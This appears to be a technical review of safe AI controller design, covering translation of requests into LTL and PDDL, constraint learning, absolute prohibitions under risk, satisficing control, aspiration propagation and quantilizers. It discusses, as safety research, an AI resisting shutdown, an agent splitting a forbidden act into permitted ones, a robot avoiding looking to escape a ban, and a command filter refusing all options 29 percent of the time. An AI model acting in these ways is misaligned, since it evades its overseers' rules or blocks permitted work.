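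General-purpose language models accept any wording, and estimates of how accurately they translate it vary widely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), calls specification "the bottleneck" for safe AI agents and reports that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) and describe models from 2024. GPT-4o scored 24.8 percent without examples, and a version of Gemma 2 27B trained for the task scored 34.2 percent.

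The models were describing the starting state and goal of small puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), not translating constraints into LTL. 94.4 percent of GPT-4o's outputs were solvable, so a planner would have found a plan for most of the wrong ones too. A significant share of the errors came from adding object types that the benchmark's version of the puzzles didn't have.

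Newer models have improved on these figures. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, 2026) gave 60 problems from the same benchmark to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and allowed up to two rounds of repair. Nearly all the results had the right meaning. Translation into LTL remains much less reliable, according to Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, 2026).

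| Study | Task | Model | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Puzzles in PDDL | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
| Zuo and colleagues | Puzzles in PDDL | Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 34.2% |
| Rosa and colleagues | 60 puzzles from the same benchmark | GPT-5.5 | 93–98% |
| Rosa and colleagues | 60 puzzles from the same benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Varied LTL formulas | GPT-5.5 | 63–67% |
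| Bayat and colleagues | Varied LTL formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68–69% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Robot instructions in LTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

The LTL results probably understate how well these models would handle a typical user's request. Bayat and colleagues generated their formulas at random, so many are stranger than anything a warehouse manager would ask for. Accuracy fell as formulas grew larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested. Faulty English paraphrases also caused some of the errors. After reviewing sentences that every model had mistranslated, the researchers rewrote 29 percent of the benchmark's paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points.

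A translation can also match words to the wrong propositions. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated at most about 15 percent of requirements correctly, mainly because they used propositions that didn't match the context or didn't exist in it. The later steps are dependable once the formula is right. Bayat and colleagues built controllers for 97 percent of the correctly translated robot instructions that their software supported, and every controller satisfied its formula.

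Before building a controller, the system translates the formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. The user then has to read rather than write, which Greenman and colleagues found less error-prone. A user who read carefully would notice a missing "always". But the incorrect translation of the stopping rule would read in English as something like "always, if a person is seen, then from the next step the robot is stopped until the aisle is clear", which is almost what the user originally said, so the user might still confirm it.

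Asking another language model to check the translation is not yet a substitute for human review. Rosa and colleagues audited 24 outputs and found that the critic model's verdicts matched human judgement in 13 cases. The model accepted three of the seven outputs that people considered unfaithful.

### Learning from demonstrations and asking about examples

People often follow rules that they find hard to put into words, and software can try to infer these rules from their behaviour. The main evidence for a constraint is that someone repeatedly passes up an otherwise attractive option. Suppose a driver would take route A half the time if it were allowed. Avoiding A on ten independent trips would then have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if A is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden, so a record of ten such trips is strong evidence of a ban.

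The inference is much weaker for options the driver would rarely choose anyway. If the driver would use a slow route only 1 percent of the time, ten trips without it are just 1.1 times as likely under a ban as without one. Demonstrations therefore reveal little about harms that the demonstrator had no reason to cause, even though a controller with different abilities or goals might have one. They also don't show which rule the driver was following, since a driver who avoids route A could be obeying a ban on that route, obeying a ban on occupied aisles, or acting on a dislike of rough floors.

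Someone still has to audit the learned rule. One example that Siu and colleagues quote from the literature includes the condition that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Dantas and colleagues call the automated extraction of safety rules from demonstrations or regulations "nascent".

Software can instead ask the user about specific behaviours. Two formulas differ in meaning exactly when some run satisfies one and violates the other. For LTL, software can always find such a run if one exists. Given "if a person is seen, stop" and "if a person is present, stop", it might produce a run in which the camera is off, someone is in the aisle and the robot keeps moving. The user only has to say whether this run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so choosing among n formulas with different meanings takes at most n − 1 questions.

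The method works only if one of the candidates is right and the user judges the examples correctly. There is some indirect evidence that examples help. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people in their study might have avoided certain errors if they had also had to give one run that satisfied the formula and one that violated it. Dantas and colleagues found that existing systems that ask users to clarify ambiguous requirements reduce errors in meaning but don't eliminate them.

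The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on such tools. Its programme director, Ammann, argues in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on specifications and assumptions, so people need to understand these well. The programme aims to help people write specifications with AI, express requirements that are tacit or spread across several parties, and find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It is due to run until the end of 2027.

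### Defects in a specification

Even a faithful translation can be a bad specification. The easiest defect to detect is a conflict between demands. A user might want every parcel delivered within ten minutes and also want the robot to wait while anyone is in its aisle. No controller can meet both demands if somebody stands there for an hour. Software that builds controllers can report that the combined specification is unrealisable, and the user can decide which demand to relax. A conflict between principles written in ordinary language may go unnoticed. Dantas and colleagues make this criticism of Constitutional AI, which trains language models on a list of written principles.

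A constraint is vacuous if a controller satisfies it only because its condition never arises, as with the robot that doesn't look. Software can detect this by checking whether the controller also satisfies □¬seen, which means that the robot never sees anyone. A positive result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault. For example, if the robot uses only route C, where there are never any people, its stopping rule is vacuous but harmless.

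Loopholes are harder to find, because the controller obeys the constraint while still causing a similar harm in another way. A robot that may not be in an occupied aisle could sound its horn until everyone leaves. A checker can search for loopholes only if the designer has described the other harm, in which case the designer could forbid it.

For the same reason, checking the formula cannot reveal that a constraint is missing. If nobody mentions the fire exit, the robot may park in front of it. People seem to expect a formula to restrict even what it leaves out. Some participants in the study by Greenman and colleagues assumed that anything left out of a formula would stay as it was, but in LTL it may change at any step.

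### Absolute prohibitions under risk

A designer may want to prohibit the worst harms, however large the benefit. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that such prohibitions would make advanced AI systems safer even if absolute rules are not the right theory of morality. Suppose an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people. Either its designers would want this or the system has the wrong goals, and the second is far more likely. If the designers put the first at one in a million and the second at one in a thousand, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the system has the wrong goals. A ban will therefore almost always improve the system's behaviour, provided that it has no loopholes. A ban on killing, for example, should not lead the system to make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

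Barrington gives three other advantages:

- A system that correctly calculates that replacing humanity with happier beings would produce more value would still not do it.
- A system that learns by trying new actions would not have to try a catastrophic one to learn that it is bad.
- A system could have a duty not to interfere with its own shutdown, which avoids the difficult task of choosing utilities that make it exactly indifferent to being shut down.

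An absolute prohibition is simple in a deterministic model, where the agent first minimises violations of its duties and then uses ordinary value to break ties. When outcomes are uncertain, the same ranking would stop a delivery van from leaving the depot, because every journey carries some chance of killing someone. But banning only acts that are certain to kill would allow almost any act.

Barrington proposes calculating the expected severity of the violations and rounding it to the nearest multiple of some number n. In the warehouse, let each entry into an occupied aisle have a severity of 1 and let n be 0.01. Route A's expected severity of 0.02 stays the same, while route B's 0.001 rounds to zero, the same as route C's. The agent therefore chooses B over C because B allows more deliveries. Here the rule works like the user's risk limit of 0.005, but it also gives sensible results when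 every option is too risky. If the only choices have risks of 0.021 and 0.022, both round to 0.02, and the agent may choose the second for a large enough benefit. Severe harms don't disappear in the rounding, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people still means 1,000 expected deaths.

The rule fails when risks accumulate. The risk of entry on each run of route B rounds to zero, but over 1,000 runs an entry is more likely than not. Barrington notices that an agent could split one forbidden act into many permitted ones, and suggests finer rounding as the agent takes more risk. A simple version is a risk budget. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the sum of the individual probabilities, even if the violations are not independent, so a robot whose individual risks add up to at most 0.005 keeps its overall risk within that limit.

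Once the robot has used up its budget for a shift, it has to take route C, which is too slow to meet the user's threshold. The user also has to decide how long each budget lasts and which robots share it. If 100 robots each have a budget of 0.005, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one entry per shift can reach 39 percent. Applying the limit to a whole controller instead of to each act prevents the splitting trick, but the user still has to say how many robots and how many hours the limit covers.

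Risk limits can also make an act right only because the agent lacks information. In an example from Barrington, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger only frightens her. A 1 percent risk of killing rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger to save the others. But if he knew the loaded chamber was next, he would be forbidden to pull the trigger, and if he knew an empty one was next, he would have no reason to. Not pulling is therefore right in both cases. By the sure-thing principle, it should also be right when he doesn't know which chamber is next, so the risk limit violates the principle. Barrington accepts the violation as a natural consequence of having a duty.

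It follows that Ronnie should refuse to look into the revolver even if looking has no drawback of its own, because once he looked he would never pull the trigger, and the others might die. The warehouse robot can have the same incentive not to look. Route B's risk is low enough to ignore if the robot doesn't look, but if it looks and sees someone, entering the aisle would be a certain violation, so it has to wait. Barrington's proposal also counts violations as bad when breaking ties, which gives the robot a reason to look if a violation is worse than the delay, but this doesn't help with Ronnie. A more direct remedy is to add a constraint that the robot may enter an aisle only after checking it.

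### The burden compared with a utility function

Constraints are easier to audit than utility functions. A controller that satisfies a list of constraints satisfies each one, so auditors can review the list a line at a time, and adding a line never weakens the others. In a utility function, the effect of a penalty depends on how much the robot can gain by incurring it. The penalty of 800 deliveries kept the robot off route A until a faster robot arrived, although nobody had changed the penalty. Users may also find it easier to compare a risk limit with accident records than to decide how many deliveries an entry is worth.

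The evidence that constraints are easy to audit is weaker than this suggests. Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues would have done better by approving everything. But neither Siu and colleagues nor Greenman and colleagues asked people to audit a utility function, which could be harder still. Setting a risk limit also requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable to the people in the aisles. Ammann treats this as a separate research problem, and wants ways for affected groups to deliberate over acceptable risks and combine their preferences.

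The main argument for utility functions is that they might account for harms nobody listed. A list of prohibitions permits everything it leaves out. A handwritten utility function has the same gap, and an optimiser using one will block the fire exit whenever doing so saves a second, while a satisficer may or may not. But a utility function learned from people's judgements of whole situations might give a blocked exit a low value even if nobody had listed it. That would be a real advantage, but it isn't guaranteed, as shown by the railway proxy, which was accurate except about the crash.

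Users can state what is acceptable instead of what is forbidden, so that anything they don't mention is forbidden by default. For example, they can specify an aspiration set, which is the set of expected outcomes they declare acceptable. This protects them from some harms they didn't foresee, but only if the description of outcomes covers those harms. If the description doesn't distinguish a blocked fire exit from a clear one, an acceptable outcome may include either.

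## Satisficing choice rules and what each one guarantees

An aspiration set usually leaves several acceptable actions at each step, and how the controller picks among them can matter as much as which actions it accepts. In the railway example, the satisficer that picked at random usually avoided the crash, but one with the same threshold that always picked the action with the highest proxy value would cause it every time. A guarantee for a satisficing controller must therefore either specify how the controller picks or hold whichever acceptable action it picks.

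Researchers have proved guarantees for at least three satisficing choice rules. Satisficing control, which comes from engineering, accepts every action whose benefit is large enough relative to its cost. Aspiration propagation steers the expected result of a run into the aspiration set. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions of a trusted source, such as a human operator.

### Benefit against cost

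Satisficing control grew out of the philosopher Isaac Levi's epistemic utility theory, which concerns when to reject a hypothesis. The goal is to avoid error rather than to find the truth at once. An inquirer gives each hypothesis a probability and a weight for how informative it would be to rule it out. The probabilities sum to 1, as do the weights. The inquirer rejects any hypothesis whose probability is less than b times its weight. Suppose a detective gives three suspects probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and would learn the same amount from clearing any of them, so each has a weight of 1/3. With b = 0.6, the detective clears anyone with a probability below 0.2, which leaves two suspects. With b = 1, the threshold is 1/3 and only the first suspect remains.

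*A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control* (Goodrich, Stirling and Frost, 1998) applies the same test to actions. It replaces probability with "accuracy", how well an action serves the controller's main goal, and informational value with "liability", which covers drawbacks such as fuel use or exposure to hazards. The controller keeps every action whose accuracy is at least b times its liability. Each quantity adds up to 1 over the available actions, so if b is at most 1, some action always passes. If none passed, accuracy would be lower than liability for every action, and the two totals couldn't be equal.

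Simon's chooser may find no acceptable action. A rule that grades actions against each other always accepts at least one, even when every option is terrible.

When several actions pass, Goodrich and colleagues remove any action that another one beats on accuracy or liability without being worse on the other. They often then choose the action that maximises accuracy minus b times liability. They prove that this choice is the optimal control for two standard kinds of problem if the controller plans over the whole task and b gives the two costs their original weights. One kind is holding a system near a set point with quadratic costs, and the other is reaching a target in minimum time.

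Shorter planning made the controller slightly worse. When it planned one step ahead, its cost on an unstable linear system was about 4 percent above the optimum. When it planned two steps ahead in a simulation of a boat crossing strong currents to an island, the trip took about 17 percent longer. The same method swung a hanging pendulum upright and balanced it, even when the pendulum's mass varied at random. But these results are from simulations, and the 1998 theorems don't prove that a controller with a short horizon will bring a system to rest.

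### A guarantee that the system settles

The missing proof came from a different measure of benefit, based on a control Lyapunov function, V, which assigns a number to every state of a system. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it grows without limit far from the target. At every state except the target, some action makes V decrease. A controller that always chooses such an action brings the system to the target, as a ball rolling downhill ends up at the bottom of a bowl.

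Beard, Young and Stirling (2001), in *Nonlinear regulation using the satisficing paradigm*, combined this idea with the satisficing test, and Curtis and Beard (2004), in *Satisficing: a new approach to constructive nonlinear control*, developed it further. For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the control, the benefit of u is the rate at which V falls. The cost combines a charge for being in state x with a charge for effort. Ren (2004), in *Consensus Seeking, Formation Keeping, and Trajectory Tracking in Multiple Vehicle Cooperative Control*, sets out the resulting rule, which amounts to accepting u if

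m · benefit ≥ cost,

where m is a positive number that the designer chooses.

The system ẋ = x + u moves away from zero if nobody controls it. Let V = x²/2, which changes at the rate x(x + u), so the benefit is −x(x + u). Let the cost be x² + u² and let m be 5. A proportional controller, u = −kx, has a benefit of (k − 1)x² and a cost of (1 + k²)x². It passes if 5(k − 1) ≥ 1 + k², which rearranges to (k − 2)(k − 3) ≤ 0. The rule therefore accepts gains k from 2 to 3.

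| Gain k | Cost ÷ benefit | Passes with m = 5? | Total cost from x₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.5 | no | 3.25 x₀² |
| 2 | 5 | yes | 2.5 x₀² |
| 2.414 | 4.83 | yes | 2.414 x₀² (the optimum) |
| 3 | 5 | yes | 2.5 x₀² |
| 4 | 5.67 | no | 2.83 x₀² |

Every accepted gain k is at least 2, so under ẋ = (1 − k)x the system converges to zero at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. The rule also bounds the total cost, because it keeps the cost at each moment to at most 5 times the rate at which V is falling. V starts at x₀²/2 and can't fall below zero, so the total cost is at most 5 · x₀²/2 = 2.5x₀². The optimal cost is (1 + √2)x₀², or about 2.414x₀², so any accepted controller costs at most 3.6 percent more than the optimum.

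The same argument works for any system and any fixed m. If the cost is positive away from the target, V keeps falling and the total cost never exceeds m·V(x₀). Both guarantees hold however the controller picks among the accepted actions, as long as its choices vary smoothly enough for the equations to have a solution. In the example, it could vary its gain between 2 and 3 to save battery or reduce noise. The model is deterministic, so the guarantees hold on every run.

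A designer can compute the whole accepted set. The rule is a quadratic inequality in u, which Curtis and Beard solve with a lemma restated by Won (2005) in *State-Feedback Optimal Controllers for Deterministic Nonlinear Systems*. The solutions fill a ball (or an ellipsoid) around a midpoint. With a single control, the solution reduces to the quadratic formula, which gives u = −2.5x ± 0.5x in the example. Beard and colleagues show that every satisficing control supplies a "universal formula", a recipe that turns any control Lyapunov function into a stabilising controller. *A graphical understanding of Lyapunov-based nonlinear control* presents the best-known recipes, including one that always takes the smallest sufficient control, as different selections from such sets.

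An optimiser would instead solve a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. That is easy for the example but usually intractable for nonlinear systems with many variables, whereas the satisficing test needs only V and the current state. In *Control of Passive Systems using the Satisficing Paradigm*, Gouvêa, Lizarralde and Beard (2004) describe finding V as an open problem in general. They avoid it for passive systems, which can't release more energy than they have received and stored. For these systems, the benefit depends only on the control and a measured output. They also prove that a controller of this kind turns a rigid body, such as a satellite, to a chosen orientation.

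The guarantees also depend on the choice of V. In the example, no action passes if m is below about 4.83, and that threshold times V happens to equal the optimal cost exactly, which is why the ceiling is so close to the optimum. With V = x⁴/4 instead, no fixed m works, because the benefit shrinks faster than the cost near the target. Letting m grow as the state approaches the target restores the proof that the system settles, but not the ceiling on total cost.

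Ren and Beard (2004), in *Trajectory Tracking for Unmanned Air Vehicles With Velocity and Heading Rate Constraints*, add hard limits on the controls. A small fixed-wing drone stalls if it flies too slowly, and its turning rate is limited, so its permitted speeds and turning rates form a rectangle. The controls that make V fall fast enough form a half-plane. Ren and Beard construct a V for which the half-plane always overlaps the rectangle, and any sufficiently regular choice from the overlap drives the tracking error to zero.

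In their simulation, a conventional controller with its commands clipped to the rectangle tracked the path much worse than their own controller did. However, they ran their own controller with a parameter far below the minimum in their theorem, so the theorem doesn't cover the controller they tested. It still worked well, which suggests that the theorem is conservative.

A control Lyapunov function V guarantees that the system reaches its goal, but not that it stays safe on the way. V can decrease steadily while the warehouse robot drives to its dock through an occupied aisle, unless the designer adds a separate constraint to prevent this.

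### Optimal for a cost nobody chose

Curtis and Beard also identify a class of satisficing controllers that are "inverse optimal", meaning that, given the controller, one can find a sensible cost that it minimises. Designers normally choose the cost first and derive the controller from it.

For ẋ = x + u, a constant gain k minimises the total of qx² + u² when q = k² − 2k. A gain of 2.414 gives q = 1, the cost in the example. A gain of 3 gives q = 3, so it is optimal when squared distance from the target counts three times as much. A gain of 2 gives q = 0, so it is optimal when only effort counts, provided that the system has to settle. A gain of 1.5 also makes the system settle, but it would require q = −0.75, which rewards distance from the target, so it isn't optimal for any reasonable cost of this form.

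Passing the benefit test is therefore not enough for inverse optimality. With m = 7, the rule accepts gains from about 1.44 to 5.56, including 1.5. *Satisficing control for multi-agent formation maneuvers* (Ren, Beard and Curtis, 2002) uses a smaller "robustly satisficing" set to get inverse optimality as well. It shows that, under certain conditions, controls from this set keep the formation error of a group of robots bounded and complete the manoeuvre in finite time.

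Engineers value inverse optimality mainly for its robustness. Suppose a worn motor delivers only 60 percent of the commanded force. A gain of 2 then acts like a gain of 1.2, which still brings the system to zero, but a gain of 1.5 acts like 0.9 and the system diverges. Every inverse-optimal gain in the example tolerates any loss of less than half the commanded force, and any amplification. Won proves the same margin for controllers built from the midpoint formula if the term they add to the midpoint doesn't slow the fall of V. In the example this covers gains from 2.5 to 3. Gains from 2 to 2.5 also have the margin, so Won's condition is stricter than necessary.

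Recent work extends the approach to harder systems and to safety. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (Kim, Todorovski and Krstić, 2025) designs inverse-optimal controllers for parking a unicycle-like vehicle without solving the Bellman-type equation. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that change a controller's unsafe actions as little as possible. It proves that if feedback can keep a system safe, up to an error that depends on the size of the disturbances, an inverse-optimal controller can too.

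An inverse-optimal satisficer behaves exactly like an optimiser with a different cost, so theorems about the optimiser's robustness apply to it. This equivalence does not show whether the user would endorse that cost. For example, the gain of 3 is optimal for q = 3, but for a user who wants q = 1 it gives a cost 3.6 percent above the minimum.

### Passing an aspiration from step to step

A Lyapunov function suits a system that has to reach a target state. Many tasks instead concern totals over a run, such as parcels delivered or money spent, where chance affects the outcome. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for such tasks. The user supplies a set of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration set, and the algorithm produces a controller whose expected totals lie inside it. The set can exclude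 expected totals that are too high as well as too low.

The algorithm first works out what is possible. Let F(s) be the feasibility set of state s, which contains every expected further total that some controller can achieve from there. Let F(s, a) be the same set after the agent has committed to action a. At the end of a run nothing more can happen, so F contains only zero. Before that,

F(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ f(s, a, s′) + F(s′) ],

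where f(s, a, s′) is what the step itself adds to the total. F(s) consists of all the averages that the agent can produce by choosing among actions at random. This is the Bellman equation with sets in place of numbers. When there is only one quantity, each set is an interval, and the agent needs only its two ends.

During the run, the agent carries a current aspiration E, which always lies inside F(s). It updates E in two steps:

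- From state to action: it gives each candidate action an aspiration inside F(s, a), and chooses probabilities for the actions so that the average of their aspirations lies in E.
- From action to next state: it gives each possible next state an aspiration inside F(s′), so that their average, plus what the step adds, lies in the aspiration of the chosen action.

Suppose a warehouse robot should deliver an expected 7 parcels to a shelf, because fewer would leave the shelf half empty and more would overfill it. The robot can achieve any expected total from 2 to 6 with a small cart, and any from 8 to 12 with a large one. Neither range includes 7, so the algorithm tosses a fair coin to choose between the small cart with a target of 6 and the large cart with a target of 8. The expected total is then ½·6 + ½·8 = 7.

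Suppose also that the large cart delivers 3 parcels immediately, and that the aisles are then crowded or clear with equal probability. The robot can expect to deliver 3 to 5 more parcels if they are crowded, and 7 to 13 more if they are clear. An aim of 8 is at the bottom of the large cart's overall range, so the robot then aims for the bottom of whichever range applies.

| What happens | Probability | Expected total |
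|---|---|---|
| Small cart | ½ | 6 |
| Large cart, crowded aisles | ¼ | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Large cart, clear aisles | ¼ | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Average | | 7 |

The proof works backwards from the end of the run. The last aspiration is zero, and the agent meets it. If the agent meets its aspiration, in expectation, from every possible next state, then the action-to-state step ensures that it meets the aspiration of the action it chose, and the state-to-action step ensures that it meets the aspiration of the current state. By induction, the expected total from the start lies in the user's aspiration set. The equations for F show that both steps are always possible if the initial aspiration is feasible.

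The table also shows how weak a guarantee about averages can be. The expected total is 7 overall, but it is never 7 once the robot knows which cart it has and how busy the aisles are. The robot overfills the shelf in a quarter of shifts.

The rule for passing on an aspiration can add further variation. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a range of 0 to 10 or to one with a range of 4 to 14. An aspiration of 7 is halfway up the action's range, so the algorithm sets the next aspiration halfway up each state's range, at 5 or 9. Keeping it at 7 in both states would also be possible and far steadier. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low, but their theorem doesn't limit the variance.

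The algorithm also maximises in some cases. A robot that draws the small cart has an aim of 6, the highest total it can expect, so it must then maximise deliveries. The user can prevent this by stating an interval. With an aspiration of 6.5 to 7.5, the algorithm would give the small cart a range of 5 to 6 and the large cart a range of 8 to 9, which leaves some slack in both.

A user can also ask only for an expected total of at least some level e. The agent then starts as an ordinary satisficer. But the algorithm shifts and shrinks the aspiration during the run, so the top of a later aspiration may fall below the maximum. In those states the agent cannot choose the maximum, though an ordinary satisficer could.

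### Several quantities at once

With d quantities, the feasibility sets are many-sided shapes that can become too complicated to store. Dima and colleagues replace each one with a simplex, the simplest solid shape in d dimensions, with d + 1 corners (a triangle when d = 2). Each corner is the expected result of one reference controller, and the agent can reach any point inside the simplex by mixing these controllers. The proof still works with these smaller sets, provided that the initial simplex contains a point of the user's aspiration set.

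The three warehouse routes form such a triangle, with corners A (10, 0.02), B (8, 0.001) and C (6, 0), where the first number is deliveries an hour and the second is risk per run. The aspiration set contains every point within the user's two limits (at least 7 deliveries an hour and a risk of at most 0.005). Using B and C equally often gives 7 deliveries an hour and a risk of 0.0005, so that mixture is acceptable. The optimiser's mixture of A and B is also acceptable.

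The average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it equals 1, so a user can also ask for at least a 0.95 probability that the parcel arrives and at most a 0.005 probability that the robot enters an occupied aisle. The guarantee about averages then limits the share of runs that go wrong, which is often what the user wanted.

The computation is not much harder than ordinary planning. For each reference controller the algorithm tries, preparing for a run takes time proportional to the number of combinations of state, action and next state. Each step of the run then takes time proportional to the number of actions and, if the aspiration set is a simplex, to the fourth power of d.

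Dima and colleagues have not proved how many controllers the algorithm has to try before d + 1 of them surround the aspiration, but they conjecture that the number grows in proportion to d. In 1,000 simulated environments for each d from 1 to 8, the average was below 2d + 1. With a single quantity, the two reference controllers are its maximiser and its minimiser, so the agent has to compute the maximiser even though it may never follow it.

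The guarantee requires a finite model in which the agent can see the current state, knows the transition probabilities and never returns to a state it has left. If runs have a fixed length, adding a clock to the state meets the last requirement. The linear programme for constrained MDPs could give the same guarantee in such a model. If the designer deletes its objective and keeps its constraints, any solution defines a controller with acceptable expected totals.

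The new algorithm also lets the agent nominate any action, by any method, at each step of the run. It then finds actions that offset the nominated action's effect on the average, and gives the nominated action the highest probability that still keeps the average at the aspiration. If the robot nominates the small cart because it is lighter, it can use that cart half the time for an aspiration of 7 and three-quarters of the time for an aspiration of 6.5.

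Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom for safety. The agent could favour actions that resemble those of a trusted default policy, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. They recommend choosing at random with a bias towards safer actions rather than minimising any such safety measure outright, because minimising an imperfect safety measure can cause the same problems as maximising an imperfect utility function. None of these proposals comes with a theorem about actual harm.

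### Aspirations that rise and fall

The user's aspiration may be infeasible or too modest. Reinhard Selten developed a theory, starting with joint work with Heinz Sauermann in 1962, of how a decision-maker adjusts several aspirations without weighing them against each other. The goals are ranked by urgency, and each has a target level on a scale. If some option meets all the current levels and leaves room for more, the decision-maker picks the most urgent goal that can be raised and raises its level by one step. If no option meets them, the decision-maker lowers a designated "retreat variable" by one step and tries again. For example, a warehouse manager might lower the target for delivery speed and keep the standard for safety.

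Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, revive the theory for AI agents that approve or reject software commands. They add floors below which no aspiration may fall. If every proposed command falls below a floor, their small language model rejects them all, which a rule that only compares options with each other can't do. The model handled 83 percent of 352 security tests correctly, against 78 percent for a similar model that received the policy as text in its prompt. On a separate set of 200 cases, it scored 81.5 percent, against 85.5 percent for the similar model.

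Hegelich and colleagues prove that the controller's floors, or minimum scores, always bind, but the proof concerns scores that a neural network predicts. If the network gives a destructive command a good safety score, the floor doesn't block that command. In one group of tests where a safe option existed, the controller never approved a bad command, but it refused every option 29 percent of the time.

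### Quantilizers

Like any list of constraints, satisficing control and aspiration propagation don't protect things that nobody mentioned, such as a fire exit. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 to limit harms that the utility function leaves out, without anyone having to name them.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions. A natural choice for γ is the probability that a competent human operator would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability under γ reaches a chosen fraction q. (If the last action would overshoot q, only part of its probability counts.) It then samples from the kept actions in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it imitates the operator, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the operator might take.

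The guarantee takes one line to prove. The kept actions have a combined probability of q under γ, so sampling from them alone multiplies their probabilities by 1/q, and every other action gets probability zero. The quantilizer's probability p(a) for any action is therefore at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ p(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution, and this holds even if nobody knows what the cost function c is. If human operators block the fire exit on one run in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 blocks it on at most one run in 1,000, even if nobody has thought of fire exits. If operators enter an occupied aisle with probability 0.0004 per run, any q of at least 0.08 keeps the robot's probability of doing so within the user's limit of 0.005.

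The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the operator is equally likely to choose any of 100 plans, one of which is disastrous, and the faulty utility function ranks the disastrous plan first. A maximiser always chooses that plan, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it 10 percent of the time, exactly ten times as often as the operator.

A satisficer has this guarantee if it samples from γ among all the actions above a threshold, because it is then a quantilizer whose q is the share of γ above that threshold. In the railway example, three of the four settings are above the threshold, so q is ¾ with a uniform base distribution, and the crash has probability ¼ ÷ ¾ = ⅓. Raising the threshold weakens the guarantee. If only one ordinary plan in 1,000 is good enough, the factor 1/q is 1,000. A satisficer that picks in some other way, such as taking the first acceptable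 plan its search finds, has no such bound.

### The price of selection

The factor of 1/q applies to one choice. If an agent quantilizes each of n choices in a row, the probability of a particular sequence can be (1/q)ⁿ times its probability under the base distribution. Suppose a harm occurs only if the agent takes a certain unusual action three times in a row, and the operator takes that action 10 percent of the time, so the operator causes the harm once in 1,000 runs. If the utility function ranks that action first every time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes the harm on every run.

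To keep the overall factor at 10 over ten steps, the agent has to use q = 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79, at each step, so it can discard only the worst 21 percent of actions each time. Alternatively, it can quantilize once over plans for the whole run, which keeps the factor at 1/q however long the run is. But the number of these plans grows exponentially with the number of states, so ranking them all is impractical except in small problems. Costs that simply add up over separate, unrelated choices don't compound, and their total still grows by a factor of at most 1/q.

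The condition that costs are never negative means that prevented harm can't offset harm done, and the inequality can fail without it. Suppose half of the operator's actions do one unit of harm and the other half prevent one unit, so the average cost is zero. The inequality would then imply that the quantilizer's average cost is at most zero. But with q = 0.5 and a utility function that ranks the harmful half higher, its average cost is one unit of harm.

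To apply the theorem, the designer has to measure costs from the best possible result. The harmful actions then cost 2 and the helpful ones 0, and the operator's average cost is 1. The bound for the quantilizer is 2, which correctly allows for the worst case. The bound may be too loose to be useful where the operator's ordinary actions often prevent disasters, as a pilot's or a nurse's do.

Another objection, that a quantilizer is only an optimiser with a limit on how hard it searches, is mathematically right. Requiring the expected cost to stay within 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function is the same as requiring p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. A quantilizer maximises estimated utility under that cap by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows, until the probabilities sum to 1. It is therefore the best design for anyone who wants this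 guarantee and otherwise trusts the utility function.

An ordinary maximiser gets the same bound if it draws n plans at random from γ and takes the best. It can only choose a plan it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given plan a is at most n·γ(a). With n = 10, this matches the bound for q = 0.1.

The guarantee still holds despite the equivalence, which shows that the protection comes from limited selection. One can measure selection in bits, and choosing the top fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 for q = 0.1. Marklund and colleagues' result on limited optimisation has a similar basis, since their agent incurs a penalty for moving away from uninformed policies.

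The same limit applies to useful plans. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would accomplish a task, a quantilizer needs about 30 bits of selection to find such a plan reliably, and the bound on its harm is then a billion times the harm the operator would cause. Even if the operator caused a disaster only once in a billion runs, the bound would allow the quantilizer to cause one every time.

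## Building a controller from constraints and a threshold

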